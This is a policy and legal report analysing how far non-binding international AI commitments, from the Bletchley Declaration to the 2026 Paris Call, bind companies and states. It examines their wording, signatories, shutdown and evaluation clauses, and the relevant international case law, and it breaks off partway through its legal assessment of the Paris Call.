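# How Far Non-Binding International Commitments on Advanced AI Constrain Companies and States

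## What non-binding commitments on advanced AI are

Non-binding international commitments on advanced AI are written promises that states, AI companies, or both together make about the most capable AI systems, without intending to create legal duties. Most date from autumn 2023 or later. The United Kingdom hosted the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park that autumn, and summits in Seoul (2024) and Paris (2025) followed. The fourth, in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the Global South (Beatrice Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Fortune, 2026). Each summit produced at least one joint text, and governments added two more outside the series in autumn 2026.

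These texts usually cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. At Bletchley, governments defined the frontier by comparison with "today's most advanced models", so a model that met the definition in 2023 stopped meeting it long ago.

Judging how far non-binding commitments on advanced AI change behavior requires distinguishing political promises from legal ones. It also requires distinguishing between keeping a promise and changing behavior because of it.

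### The main instruments and who signed them

Some of the texts come from states alone, some from companies alone, and the most recent from both. The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. New Zealand joined a year later. In New Delhi, governments and companies made separate promises. At first 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed the summit declaration, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). The total later passed 90, according to *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, from CADE, a civil-society project on digital governance. The companies' own text is the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called them "voluntary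 commitments", as quoted in Outlook Business's *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability*, from the consultancy The Asia Group, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon among the firms behind the text, alongside Indian developers such as Sarvam AI.

Signatory lists can change within days. Leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission, but no companies, had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) when the President of the Republic of Finland published it on 21 September. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), published a day later, the journalist Ana-Maria Stanciuc counted 21 countries.

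The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 gained three governments within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six governments, ten companies and four civil-society signatories. One day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the same declaration under another name, listed nine governments and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined, while the Japanese developer Sakana AI and the civil-society signatories were no longer listed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by then, although the US Treasury Secretary had taken part in the meeting.

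| Date | Instrument | Who signed or issued it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct | States: the G7 leaders issued it for AI developers to follow |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | States: 28 countries and the EU |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Companies: 16 at first, more later |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | States: about 60 countries and international bodies, without the US and the UK |
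| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | States: 86 countries and two international organisations at first, 91 endorsers later |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Companies: large US developers and Indian firms, among others |
| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | States: 20 countries and the European Commission at first |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Both: nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list |

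The instruments refer back to one another. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), in the version on the Élysée's site, lists the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the September call as groundwork. "Signing" is a loose word for what happened in these cases. The Bletchley text ends with a list of the countries "represented" at the meeting, governments in New Delhi "endorsed" a declaration, and heads of government and chief executives in Paris signed by name. None of these acts is the kind of signature that begins treaty-making.

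### Treaties and soft law

A treaty is an international agreement, governed by international law, that binds the states that join it. Soft law consists of written international commitments that their makers do not intend to be legally binding. In the context of AI, a declaration is a joint statement, other than a treaty, that states and sometimes companies sign or endorse.

The parties' intention determines whether an international agreement is a treaty or a non-binding commitment. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), an article by political scientists and legal scholars on describing how law-like international arrangements are, summarises this as the established legal rule. Sometimes the parties state their intention outright. Otherwise lawyers infer it from the context, the negotiating history, the nature of the commitments and the form of the document.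 Treaties typically use the language of obligation, set out a procedure for ratification and entry into force, and are registered with the United Nations. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations has all of these features.

The standard example of a non-binding agreement is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation between the Western and Eastern blocs. Its participants specified that the text was not eligible for UN registration, signalling that international law did not govern it. A 1992 text on forests makes its non-binding status explicit in its title, which begins "Non-Legally Binding Authoritative Statement of Principles".

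A head of government can sign a non-binding document in full seriousness without taking on a legal duty. The signatory makes a political commitment by telling other governments, voters and companies what it intends to do, and they can criticize it later if it doesn't follow through.

Breaking a treaty has legal consequences that breaking a soft commitment does not. A state that has joined a treaty may not disregard it because its preferences have changed, or use its domestic law as an excuse. If it breaks the treaty and causes injury, it owes reparation, and the injured state may respond with measures of its own, such as withdrawing trade concessions. When a state breaks a soft commitment, other states can complain, appeal to shared norms and apply political pressure, but they cannot bring a legal claim under it. Abbott and colleagues left open whether this distinction matters much in practice,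 at least where a treaty has no court or similar body to apply it. They noted only that states word their agreements with great care, which suggests that states believe the distinction matters.

States and international organisations conclude treaties with one another, and companies ordinarily cannot become parties. Companies can, however, sign soft-law instruments such as declarations, which allowed OpenAI and the Kingdom of Bahrain to sign the same one in November 2026.

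A text's legal status doesn't determine how demanding it is. A declaration and a treaty can have identical content, and some treaties ask for very little. The articles of the International Monetary Fund oblige members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if the party itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. For this reason, Abbott and colleagues use "soft" more broadly than the definition above, to cover binding agreements with vague duties as well as non-binding texts.

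### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and colleagues proposed three scales to describe these mixtures. A text can rank high on one and low on another.

Obligation is how strongly a commitment binds. A tenant who has signed a lease can be taken to court for the rent, while a friend who has promised to help with the move is bound only by decency. Obligation ranges from an unconditional legal duty to an explicit denial of any legal intent. The forms in between include duties with escape clauses, duties that apply only after a state has considered its own circumstances, and appeals to try.

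Precision is how exactly a commitment's wording specifies what the signatory must do. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" leaves a driver little to interpret, while "do not drive recklessly" leaves much more. Within a country, the second kind of rule works well enough because courts decide case by case what counts as reckless. Between countries there is often no such court, and the actors a vague rule is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves. Abbott and colleagues write that some treaty provisions are so general that nobody can meaningfully assess whether a state has complied.

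Delegation is how far the parties have given a third party authority to interpret the rules, apply them or settle disputes. Players in a park football game call their own fouls, which often works well until a call matters, while a league match has a referee to make those decisions.

Real agreements combine legal obligation, precision and delegation in most of the possible ways. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but delegates almost no authority to third parties. The Helsinki Final Act was moderately precise, but it created no legal obligation and delegated little authority.

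An instrument's position can also change over time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was explicitly aspirational, but the later International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights turned much of its content into binding duties and set up modest institutions to oversee them. Turning a voluntary commitment into law, a contract or an enforceable standard is called hardening. The AI instruments in the table are all low on the obligation scale, but their signatories were still free to make the commitments precise and to appoint someone to check compliance.

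### Compliance, implementation and effectiveness

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left a rule's effects out of their three scales so that people could still ask whether more law-like rules work better. A footnote in their article, which credits the philosopher of law Fred Schauer, shows how a vague rule can change behavior more than a precise one. If drivers on a road normally go at 50 miles per hour, a new speed limit of 55 is precise and every driver obeys it, but nobody slows down. A sign that reads "drive slowly" is vague, but drivers who take it to mean ten miles per hour below their usual speed will slow to 40.

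This report distinguishes between implementation, compliance and effectiveness. Implementation means putting a commitment into practice, for example by passing a law, writing a company policy, hiring staff or setting aside money. Compliance is conduct that matches what the commitment requires, whatever the reason for it. Effectiveness is the change in conduct or risk that the commitment caused, measured against what would have happened without it.

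If ten companies sign a promise to test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, and nine of them do so a year later, compliance is 90%. But if eight of the nine were already testing before they signed, those eight complied without having to implement anything new, and the promise led at most one company to start testing. Even that company may have started for another reason, such as a large customer's demand for tests or a new law requiring them. The tenth company may have implemented the promise without complying with it, by writing a testing policy and hiring a team but then releasing a model untested under commercial pressure.

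Comparing the nine companies that test now with the eight that tested the year before only approximates the promise's effect, which is the difference between what companies do now and what they would have done if nobody had signed. If all eight would have continued anyway and the ninth would not have started, the promise accounts for one company in ten. If the ninth would also have started anyway, it accounts for none. If, without the promise, competition would have driven three of the eight to stop and the ninth would not have started, only five would be testing, so the promise accounts for four in ten. An observer who knows only that nine companies test now cannot tell which of these cases is true.

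States and companies choose what they sign, and they prefer promises that demand little of them, such as promises to do what they would have done anyway. This selection effect makes compliance look like effectiveness. It also makes comparisons between signatories and non-signatories unreliable. If companies that signed test more than those that did not, the reason may be that careful companies sign, and signing may have had no effect. To isolate the effect of a promise, a researcher also needs records of conduct from before the signing, a comparison group that was similar at the outset, or a case in which a signatory kept the promise even though doing so was clearly against its interests.

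For AI commitments such evidence is scattered, and each kind answers a different question:

- From the wording of the texts a reader can establish who promised what, and how exactly.
- Legal doctrine answers whether a promise outside any treaty can still have legal consequences.
- Theories of cooperation give reasons why a state or company might keep a promise that no court enforces, and under what conditions it would stop.
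- Audits of companies measure compliance. They can speak to effectiveness only where the auditors also know what a company did before it signed.
- Budgets answer whether money for safety research followed the promises, and how much.
- The security record answers whether companies put the protections they promised in place, and whether those protections held.
- The later conduct of states, including the laws they passed and the institutions they funded or cut, bears on whether governments acted on their declarations.
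- Studies of treaties in older fields, where researchers have decades of data and sometimes usable comparison groups, help to answer how much legal force adds.

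## What the declarations promise, clause by clause

Outsiders can more easily tell whether signatories kept a commitment if it includes a deadline, a number, a duty to report or an outside judge. But the wording is not evidence of what anyone did afterwards, because a company can ignore a strict clause it signed or take the same precautions without signing anything.

How much a clause promises depends largely on its verb. A company that writes "we commit to test our models" has made a promise about its own conduct. A government that writes "we encourage companies to test their models", or "we call on" them to do so, has only expressed a wish about what companies do. "We recognise the importance of testing" is an opinion, which a government can hold without acting on it. "We take note of" is weaker still, because in United Nations usage it expresses neither approval nor disapproval. A qualifier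 can undo even a strong verb. A government that promises to act "as appropriate" can decide that no action is appropriate, so critics can hardly ever show that it broke the promise.

### What governments promised, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The strongest verb in the November 2023 Bletchley declaration, as published by the UK government, is "resolve". Governments avoided the verb "commit". They resolved to work together on safe AI, intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, support an international network of scientific research on frontier safety, and sustain a global dialogue. These are all promises to cooperate with one another, and no government undertook to pass a particular law, spend a given amount or inspect a company. The only future date in the text is 2024, when they planned to meet again.

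On frontier risks, governments resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The phrase "as appropriate" applies only to acting, and each government decides for itself whether acting is appropriate. That phrase or "where appropriate" appears four more times, including in passages on classifying risks and coordinating national policies.

Companies did not sign the declaration, but governments used it to affirm that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. They also encouraged "all relevant actors" to be transparent about their plans for measuring and limiting dangerous capabilities. A company that followed this advice exactly would have to be as open about its plans as the context called for, but it would not have to carry them out.

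Companies did take part in a narrower text from the same meeting. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the chair, records that leaders of ten countries and the EU had "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and AI developers together, as had industry leaders from firms including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. China, which had joined the main declaration, is not among the ten countries. The statement is the British host's account of what the others recognised, and recognising the importance of working together on tests is a weaker commitment than promising to run them.

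Six months later, in Seoul, ministers addressed risk thresholds, the levels of risk or capability beyond which a developer should not go without further safeguards. According to *Policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit Paris*, a paper from the European think tank CFG, they recognised that governments had a role in identifying these thresholds. CFG urged the countries due to meet in Paris to take the first joint steps towards standardised international thresholds.

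The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 disappointed those who had hoped for firmer commitments. *The Paris Summit*, from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, judged that it contained no substantial commitments to AI safety. The British government refused to sign, partly because the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance", as quoted in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, an opinion column in the Deccan Herald, suggested that firmer wording might have included a deadline for binding international laws and clearer thresholds for when AI systems reach certain levels of capability. In the same column, the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued that the summit should have turned the earlier voluntary commitments into requirements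 for companies to test new systems before releasing them and share the results.

The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 is weaker still on safety, in part because the host had chosen other subjects. Most of it covers access to AI, skills, science, economic growth and energy use. In the version that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published, governments "take note" six times, mostly of charters, platforms and playbooks connected with the summit, and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times. Governments wrote that they "remain committed" to advancing their "shared aspirations". The words "risk", "safety" and "frontier" do not occur, whereas the Bletchley text uses "risk" or "risks" more than 15 times and warns of "catastrophic" harm. On security, governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

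The ministry lists 92 endorsers, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran. No other AI text in the series has such broad support. The mild wording probably helped, since endorsing the declaration did not require a government to start or stop doing anything.

### The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy

Companies went further in their written commitments than governments had. In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, South Korea's Samsung, the United Arab Emirates' G42 and China's Zhipu. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has a copy of the text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

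The companies promised to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on severe risks, by the next summit, held in France nine months later. Because the promise was to publish a document by a set date, outsiders can check whether a company kept it without the company's help, which is rare among AI commitments.

The companies also agreed on a procedure that the frameworks should follow. Each company assesses the risks of its models and sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It then explains how it will keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. The procedure ends with the strictest sentence in any of the texts. "In the extreme", the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

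The sentence is weak as law, because the companies described the whole set of commitments as voluntary and so intended no legal duty. It is still a strong political promise, because they chose the verb "commit" and did not add "as appropriate". They softened the promise in an earlier passage, where they said that their approaches "may evolve" and that they would publish any changes and their reasons. A company whose new model is about to cross a threshold could arguably raise the threshold, explain why in public, and still comply with the text.

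The sentence has a clear condition and a clear consequence, but the condition depends on thresholds that each company sets for itself. Suppose a cautious developer decides not to release any model that helps people without scientific training make a known biological weapon, while a less cautious competitor withholds only models that help trained biologists design new ones. If a model helps amateurs but adds nothing to what experts can already do, the cautious developer has to withhold it and the competitor may release it, and both will have kept the Seoul promise.

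The companies accepted some limits on this freedom. Each agreed to explain how it had chosen its thresholds and to give specific examples of situations it would find intolerable. According to a note at the end of the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, so a promise only to avoid catastrophes would fall short. The companies also agreed to define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", although governments had no common thresholds to offer.

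The ban on deployment is also better supported than the ban on development, because companies promised without qualification to assess risks before deploying a model, but only "as appropriate" before and during training. A company that skips the assessment during training may learn that a model is over the threshold only after developing it, when the company can still decline to deploy it.

The companies delegated almost no authority to outsiders. They agreed to continue developing and deploying a risky model "only if they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. The developer therefore judges whether a model is safe to release, even though it stands to earn money from the release. Companies promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, "if at all", so a company that consults nobody can keep the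 second promise by disclosing that. They also promised public transparency about all of this, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit for society. The text doesn't provide for anyone else to review how a company strikes that balance.

Alongside the procedure, the companies affirmed a list of current good practices. They promised to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but specified neither an amount nor a level of protection. They also promised to "prioritize research on societal risks", again without committing a specific amount.

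### The New Delhi promises on usage data and languages

The companies made two commitments in New Delhi. One concerns information about how people use AI and the other concerns how well models work in different languages, although Nolan called them "a pair of safety commitments". Neither restricts what a company may build or release.

Under the usage commitment, companies agreed to analyse and publish anonymised, aggregated insights into how people use their systems. The purpose, as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’*, is to "generate evidence that supports policymaking" on jobs, skills, productivity and economic change. This could help governments learn which occupations are changing, because AI companies hold the records of what people ask their models to do and governments have few other ways to find out.

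This commitment ranks low on the obligation scale because the Indian government and the companies presented it as voluntary. It is moderately precise about the kind of insights to publish, which must be aggregated and anonymous, but vague about how much a company should publish. A monthly table of tasks by occupation and country would count as published insights, and so would a single chart showing that people use a company's chatbot mainly for writing. A company that already released such reports before February 2026 could comply without changing anything, which is a clear example of the selection effect.

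Delegation would be especially valuable here, because outsiders cannot compare a published summary with the underlying records unless the company opens them. A company could leave out an embarrassing category of use without outsiders knowing, and the reported commitment includes no auditor to check for this.

The language commitment is somewhat clearer about what companies must do. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, described it as a clear though non-binding requirement that companies evaluate their models in multiple languages, and credited years of research and advocacy for it. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* gives the commitment's title as "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". Companies remain free to choose their tools and evaluation methods, according to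 Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. This flexibility makes sense in a new field with no settled tests, but it also makes results from different companies hard to compare. The commitment also doesn't require companies to improve their models, so a company that tests its model in Tamil, gets poor results and releases it anyway has still kept its commitment.

### The Call for Control as a request to others

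The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which leaders signed in September 2026, asks for stronger measures than any earlier declaration in the series, but its signatories did not promise to take them. In the text that the President of Finland published, the words "call for" introduce every proposal.

The leaders called on companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. No company signed the text, and a company cannot make testing mandatory for its competitors. The signatories could have promised to pass laws requiring testing in their own countries, but they did not.

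They called on governments and regional organisations to develop common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. The signatories are governments, so they were partly addressing themselves, but none took on a particular task. Finally, they called on UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution, but a state could do that and still reject the idea. The institution would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

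The signatories promised nothing definite, so measuring their compliance makes little sense. One can ask only whether the companies and governments they addressed responded. The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct has a similar division of roles.

Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed the Call by 22 September. Within seven weeks, the British, French and Japanese governments were listed as signatories of the Paris Call, which contains actual commitments. Of the 20 countries on the Finnish list, 15, including Germany, Spain and Australia, were missing from the 10 November Dutch list of Paris signatories. They may have needed more time, since the Paris text was then a day old and still open for signature.

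### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 contains more promises than any of the other texts that governments signed, and companies made many of them jointly with governments. The version that the Dutch government published has three strands: evaluation, responsibility, and sharing information about incidents.

On evaluation, policy makers, researchers and developers committed to establishing a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, with common technical standards and methods that keep pace with the models. The signatories focused particularly on misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on the risk that people lose control of increasingly autonomous models. They also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. This is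 more specific than anything comparable in the Bletchley text, and a standard format would let outsiders compare one company's results with another's. But signatories decide which findings are sensitive, and they wrote only that the repository "could" include test protocols and results.

The strand on responsibility opens with a strongly worded promise in which the signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" across a model's life, under the oversight of national authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. The standards are those that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, so how much the promise adds depends on the country. It adds most where an authority has recognised a standard without making it compulsory. Where such standards are already law, companies have to obey them anyway, and where an authority has neither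 established nor recognised any, there is nothing to comply with. The home authorities for Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are those of the United States, which did not sign.

The same strand has separate promises for policy makers and developers:

- Policy makers "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. They did not commit themselves to passing any such law.
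- Developers committed themselves to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also agreed to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices".
- Developers committed themselves to building mechanisms for shutting models down.
- Developers acknowledged the risk from people who strip safeguards out of models, including by "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. They promised no particular countermeasure, and added that open-weight development, in which companies publish model weights for anyone to download, has benefits worth preserving.
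- Developers recognised the importance of continuous risk management, real-time monitoring and reporting lines that protect their own researchers. They committed themselves to "working on" a clear governance structure with adequate resources and independent oversight.

On information sharing, the signatories committed themselves to reporting and early warning systems, but the details are more tentative. They "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". No clause sets a deadline for companies to report an incident or identifies who should receive the report. The firmest promise on information sharing comes from policy makers, who committed themselves to offering whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation.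 A researcher could check whether each signatory country has such a channel.

The published texts differ slightly. The version from the Prime Minister of Canada lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the urgent priorities. The Dutch and Élysée versions add "verification". The word is in the preamble, so it does not change any particular promise.

### Who signed the Paris Call, and when

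The lists also differ, because the Paris Call stayed open for new endorsements. Any statement about who signed it therefore needs a date.

| Signatories | Canadian list, 9 November 2026 | Dutch list, 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI, Domyn | The same, without Sakana AI |
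| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list. Their absence limits the reach of the Paris Call more than its wording does. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, and Google's models are among the strongest. Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and Zhipu had all signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but are missing from the Paris lists. Of the original 16 Seoul companies, only Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed in Paris.

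### The shutdown clause

The Paris clause on shutting models down is the one that most directly concerns loss of control. Developers committed to "fail-safe mechanisms" for shutting down model operations "within their control". The commitment also covers training and internal use, and the text gives restrictions, pauses and shutdowns as examples.

Like the Seoul promise, this clause is non-binding but uses the verb "commit" without adding "as appropriate". The lack of a qualifier is probably deliberate, because the previous sentence, on independent evaluators, has two.

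The clause requires the mechanism to work during training and internal use, the stages that outsiders see least. Many safety promises concern the release of a model to the public, but a developer may run a powerful model inside the company for months before release, or never release it. A clause about "deployment" might not have covered these earlier stages.

Other parts are loose. The words "within their control" exclude downloaded copies of a model, since a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot switch those copies off. The examples in parentheses include "restrictions", so a company might claim to have complied by installing a tool that limits what a model can do without stopping it. The signatories also did not specify how fast a shutdown has to be, who in the company may order one, or how often the company has to test the mechanism, which may fail when needed if nobody has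 tested it.

Most importantly, the clause commits developers to having a way of stopping a model but does not specify when they would use it. The Seoul promise includes a condition for stopping, without mentioning the means. A company that has signed both has therefore promised to have a way of stopping a model and to use it at a threshold the company sets itself.

The clause does not appoint anyone to inspect the shutdown mechanism. A national authority could take on that role under the general promise to comply with national standards, if it adopted a standard for shutdown mechanisms and checked that companies met it. Otherwise, outsiders have to take the company's word that the mechanism exists or persuade the company to demonstrate it.

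### The dispute over shared risk limits

CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, objected that the Paris Call lacks teeth and sets no shared risk limits, according to Stanciuc. The first complaint is about the lack of consequences for signatories that break their word, while the second is about the lack of lines that no signatory may cross. The signatories could have agreed on a limit without penalties, and it would still have been useful because journalists, customers and governments could have seen when a company crossed it.

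In September 2025 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, executive director of CeSIA, which had been arguing for common limits for some time, announced a Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its more than 200 supporters, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, urged governments to reach a consensus by the end of 2026. holo.mg's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes the argument that countries that cannot yet agree on what they want from AI "must at least agree on what AI must never do". As the Seoul example of the two developers shows, as long as each company sets its own limits, a cautious company loses business to a less cautious one, and the public faces whatever risk the least cautious company accepts.

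President Macron defended the result by pointing to its breadth. In a post that Stanciuc reproduced, he wrote that everyone had made commitments on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. He said each party's commitment would guarantee safety.

This does not answer CeSIA's objection, since a company can evaluate its models, share alerts and accept responsibility while still choosing how much risk to take. The text of the Paris Call supports a better defense. Its signatories promised common standards and evaluation methods, and companies cannot comply with a common limit unless they measure risk in the same way. On this view, measurement has to come first, and limits can follow once scores from different laboratories are comparable.

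That order is reasonable, but the signatories set no date for the common framework and did not say it would contain limits. In Seoul, two and a half years earlier, governments had already recognised their role in identifying thresholds. CeSIA's criticism of the wording is therefore correct. Whether the omission was a necessary first compromise or a way to put off the hard part will depend on what the framework contains.

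### Principles without signatories

The newest text is also among the softest. In September 2026 King Charles III convened AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland. On 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions, published the ten resulting principles, calling them a framework for a "human-centred approach" to AI (Ditchley Foundation, 2026, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*). Google DeepMind, Nvidia and OpenAI were among those who helped to draw them up (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*). The principles are voluntary, with no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism (Faisal, 2026, *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*). Without such a list, critics cannot accuse any particular company of breaking its word.

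### Money, security measures, deadlines and verification

None of the texts below is known to name a sum of money. Where signatories mentioned resources, they used words such as "invest", "sufficient" and "adequate", which any budget can satisfy. Companies promised specific protections in Seoul and Paris, for model weights and for shutting models down, but set no standard for either. The Seoul commitments have the only clear deadline for action, which passed in February 2025. Independent evaluation appears in several texts, usually with a qualifier, but no signatories appointed a body to check whether they had kept their promises.

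| Text | Sum of money | Specified security measure | Deadline | Verification step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | None | None | None, apart from a plan to meet again in 2024 | None |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | None; companies promise to "invest" | Protection of unreleased model weights, at no stated level | Safety framework due by the Paris summit of February 2025 | None required; companies explain whether outsiders take part |
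| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | None | None | None | None |
| New Delhi company commitments, 2026 | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Call for Control, 2026 | None | None | None | Requested of others: independent evaluation and an institution to enable verification |
| Paris Call, 2026 | None; developers promise to work on "adequate resources" | Mechanisms to shut models down; nothing on the theft of model weights | None | Independent evaluation and national oversight, with no body appointed to check the promises |

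## Legal effects of a promise that is not a treaty

A promise described as non-binding can still have legal effects. International courts have sometimes held states to texts and statements that those states regarded as political, and national courts can penalise a company over a voluntary promise. Legal doctrine shows what another government, a regulator or an injured person could do to a signatory that breaks its promise. The prospect of such action may affect what signatories do, but doctrine can't show how they actually behave.

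### How courts tell a treaty from a political text

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a written agreement between states can be a treaty "whatever its particular designation", so a document headed "minutes" or "joint statement" can be one.

In a dispute over islands, shoals and a sea boundary, Bahrain and Qatar disagreed about whether the signed minutes of a meeting were binding. Their foreign ministers and Saudi Arabia's had signed the minutes in Doha in December 1990. Under the minutes, the Saudi king would continue mediating until May 1991, after which the parties could take the dispute to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states. Qatar did so in July 1991. Bahrain objected that the minutes were only a record of negotiations, and its foreign minister stated that he had never intended to make a binding agreement.

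In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the ICJ held that the minutes of a ministers' meeting were a treaty because they listed commitments to which the governments had consented, and did not merely record the discussion. Since those commitments were in the text, the judges saw no need to ask what Bahrain's minister had privately intended. Qatar did not register the minutes with the United Nations until six months after the meeting, but the Court held that late registration, or none, does not make an agreement invalid. Whether an agreement is a treaty therefore depends on whether the parties intended to be bound, which judges determine from the wording and the circumstances.

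In 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey issued a joint communiqué in Brussels stating that the International Court of Justice should resolve their dispute over the Aegean continental shelf. Greece later relied on the communiqué to sue Turkey. In 1978 the Court accepted that a joint communiqué could in principle be a treaty, but it concluded from the terms of this one and the negotiations around it that Turkey had not unconditionally consented to be sued.

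Most of the text of the AI declarations resembles a treaty much less than either of these texts does. The Doha minutes named a court and a date after which a party could bring a case there, whereas at Bletchley governments resolved to cooperate and to act "as appropriate".

### Statements that bind the state that makes them

A state can also bind itself without any agreement. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the ICJ to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and did not appear. During 1974 the French president and ministers repeatedly and publicly announced that the current round of atmospheric tests would be the last. They asked for nothing in return, and no other state formally accepted the promise. In the *Nuclear Tests* judgments of December 1974 the Court nevertheless held that the statements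 bound France. Since this gave Australia and New Zealand what they had asked for, the Court found that there was nothing left to decide.

The 1974 ruling let the Court avoid deciding whether atmospheric testing was unlawful. When France announced underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case, but the judges refused because the ruling had concerned only atmospheric tests.

The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, drew on this and other judgments to write ten guiding principles on unilateral declarations. Under these principles, a public declaration that shows a will to be bound may create a legal obligation based on good faith. Other states may then rely on the declaration and demand that the state respect it. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can make such a declaration, orally or in writing, to one state or to the world.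 But it creates obligations only if its terms are "clear and specific", and any doubtful obligation must be read narrowly. A state may not revoke the declaration arbitrarily. A fundamental change of circumstances counts in favour of revocation, and reliance by other states counts against it.

To decide whether a declaration is binding, the Commission looks at its content, the circumstances and the reactions to it. Egypt's 1957 declaration on the Suez Canal is one of its examples of a public statement that indicated an intention to commit. In April 1995, the five permanent members of the Security Council, all nuclear powers, made statements to the Conference on Disarmament. States without nuclear weapons doubted that these statements created commitments, and the Commission remarked that the content of the statements justified those doubts.

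### The Paris Call under the 2006 principles

The Paris Call of November 2026 contains more promises than any other AI text that governments have signed, so it is the fairest one to test. It easily meets the formal conditions for a binding promise, because heads of government signed it in public and international law prescribes no particular form. But it probably would not be legally binding, since it lacks clear terms and an intention to be bound.

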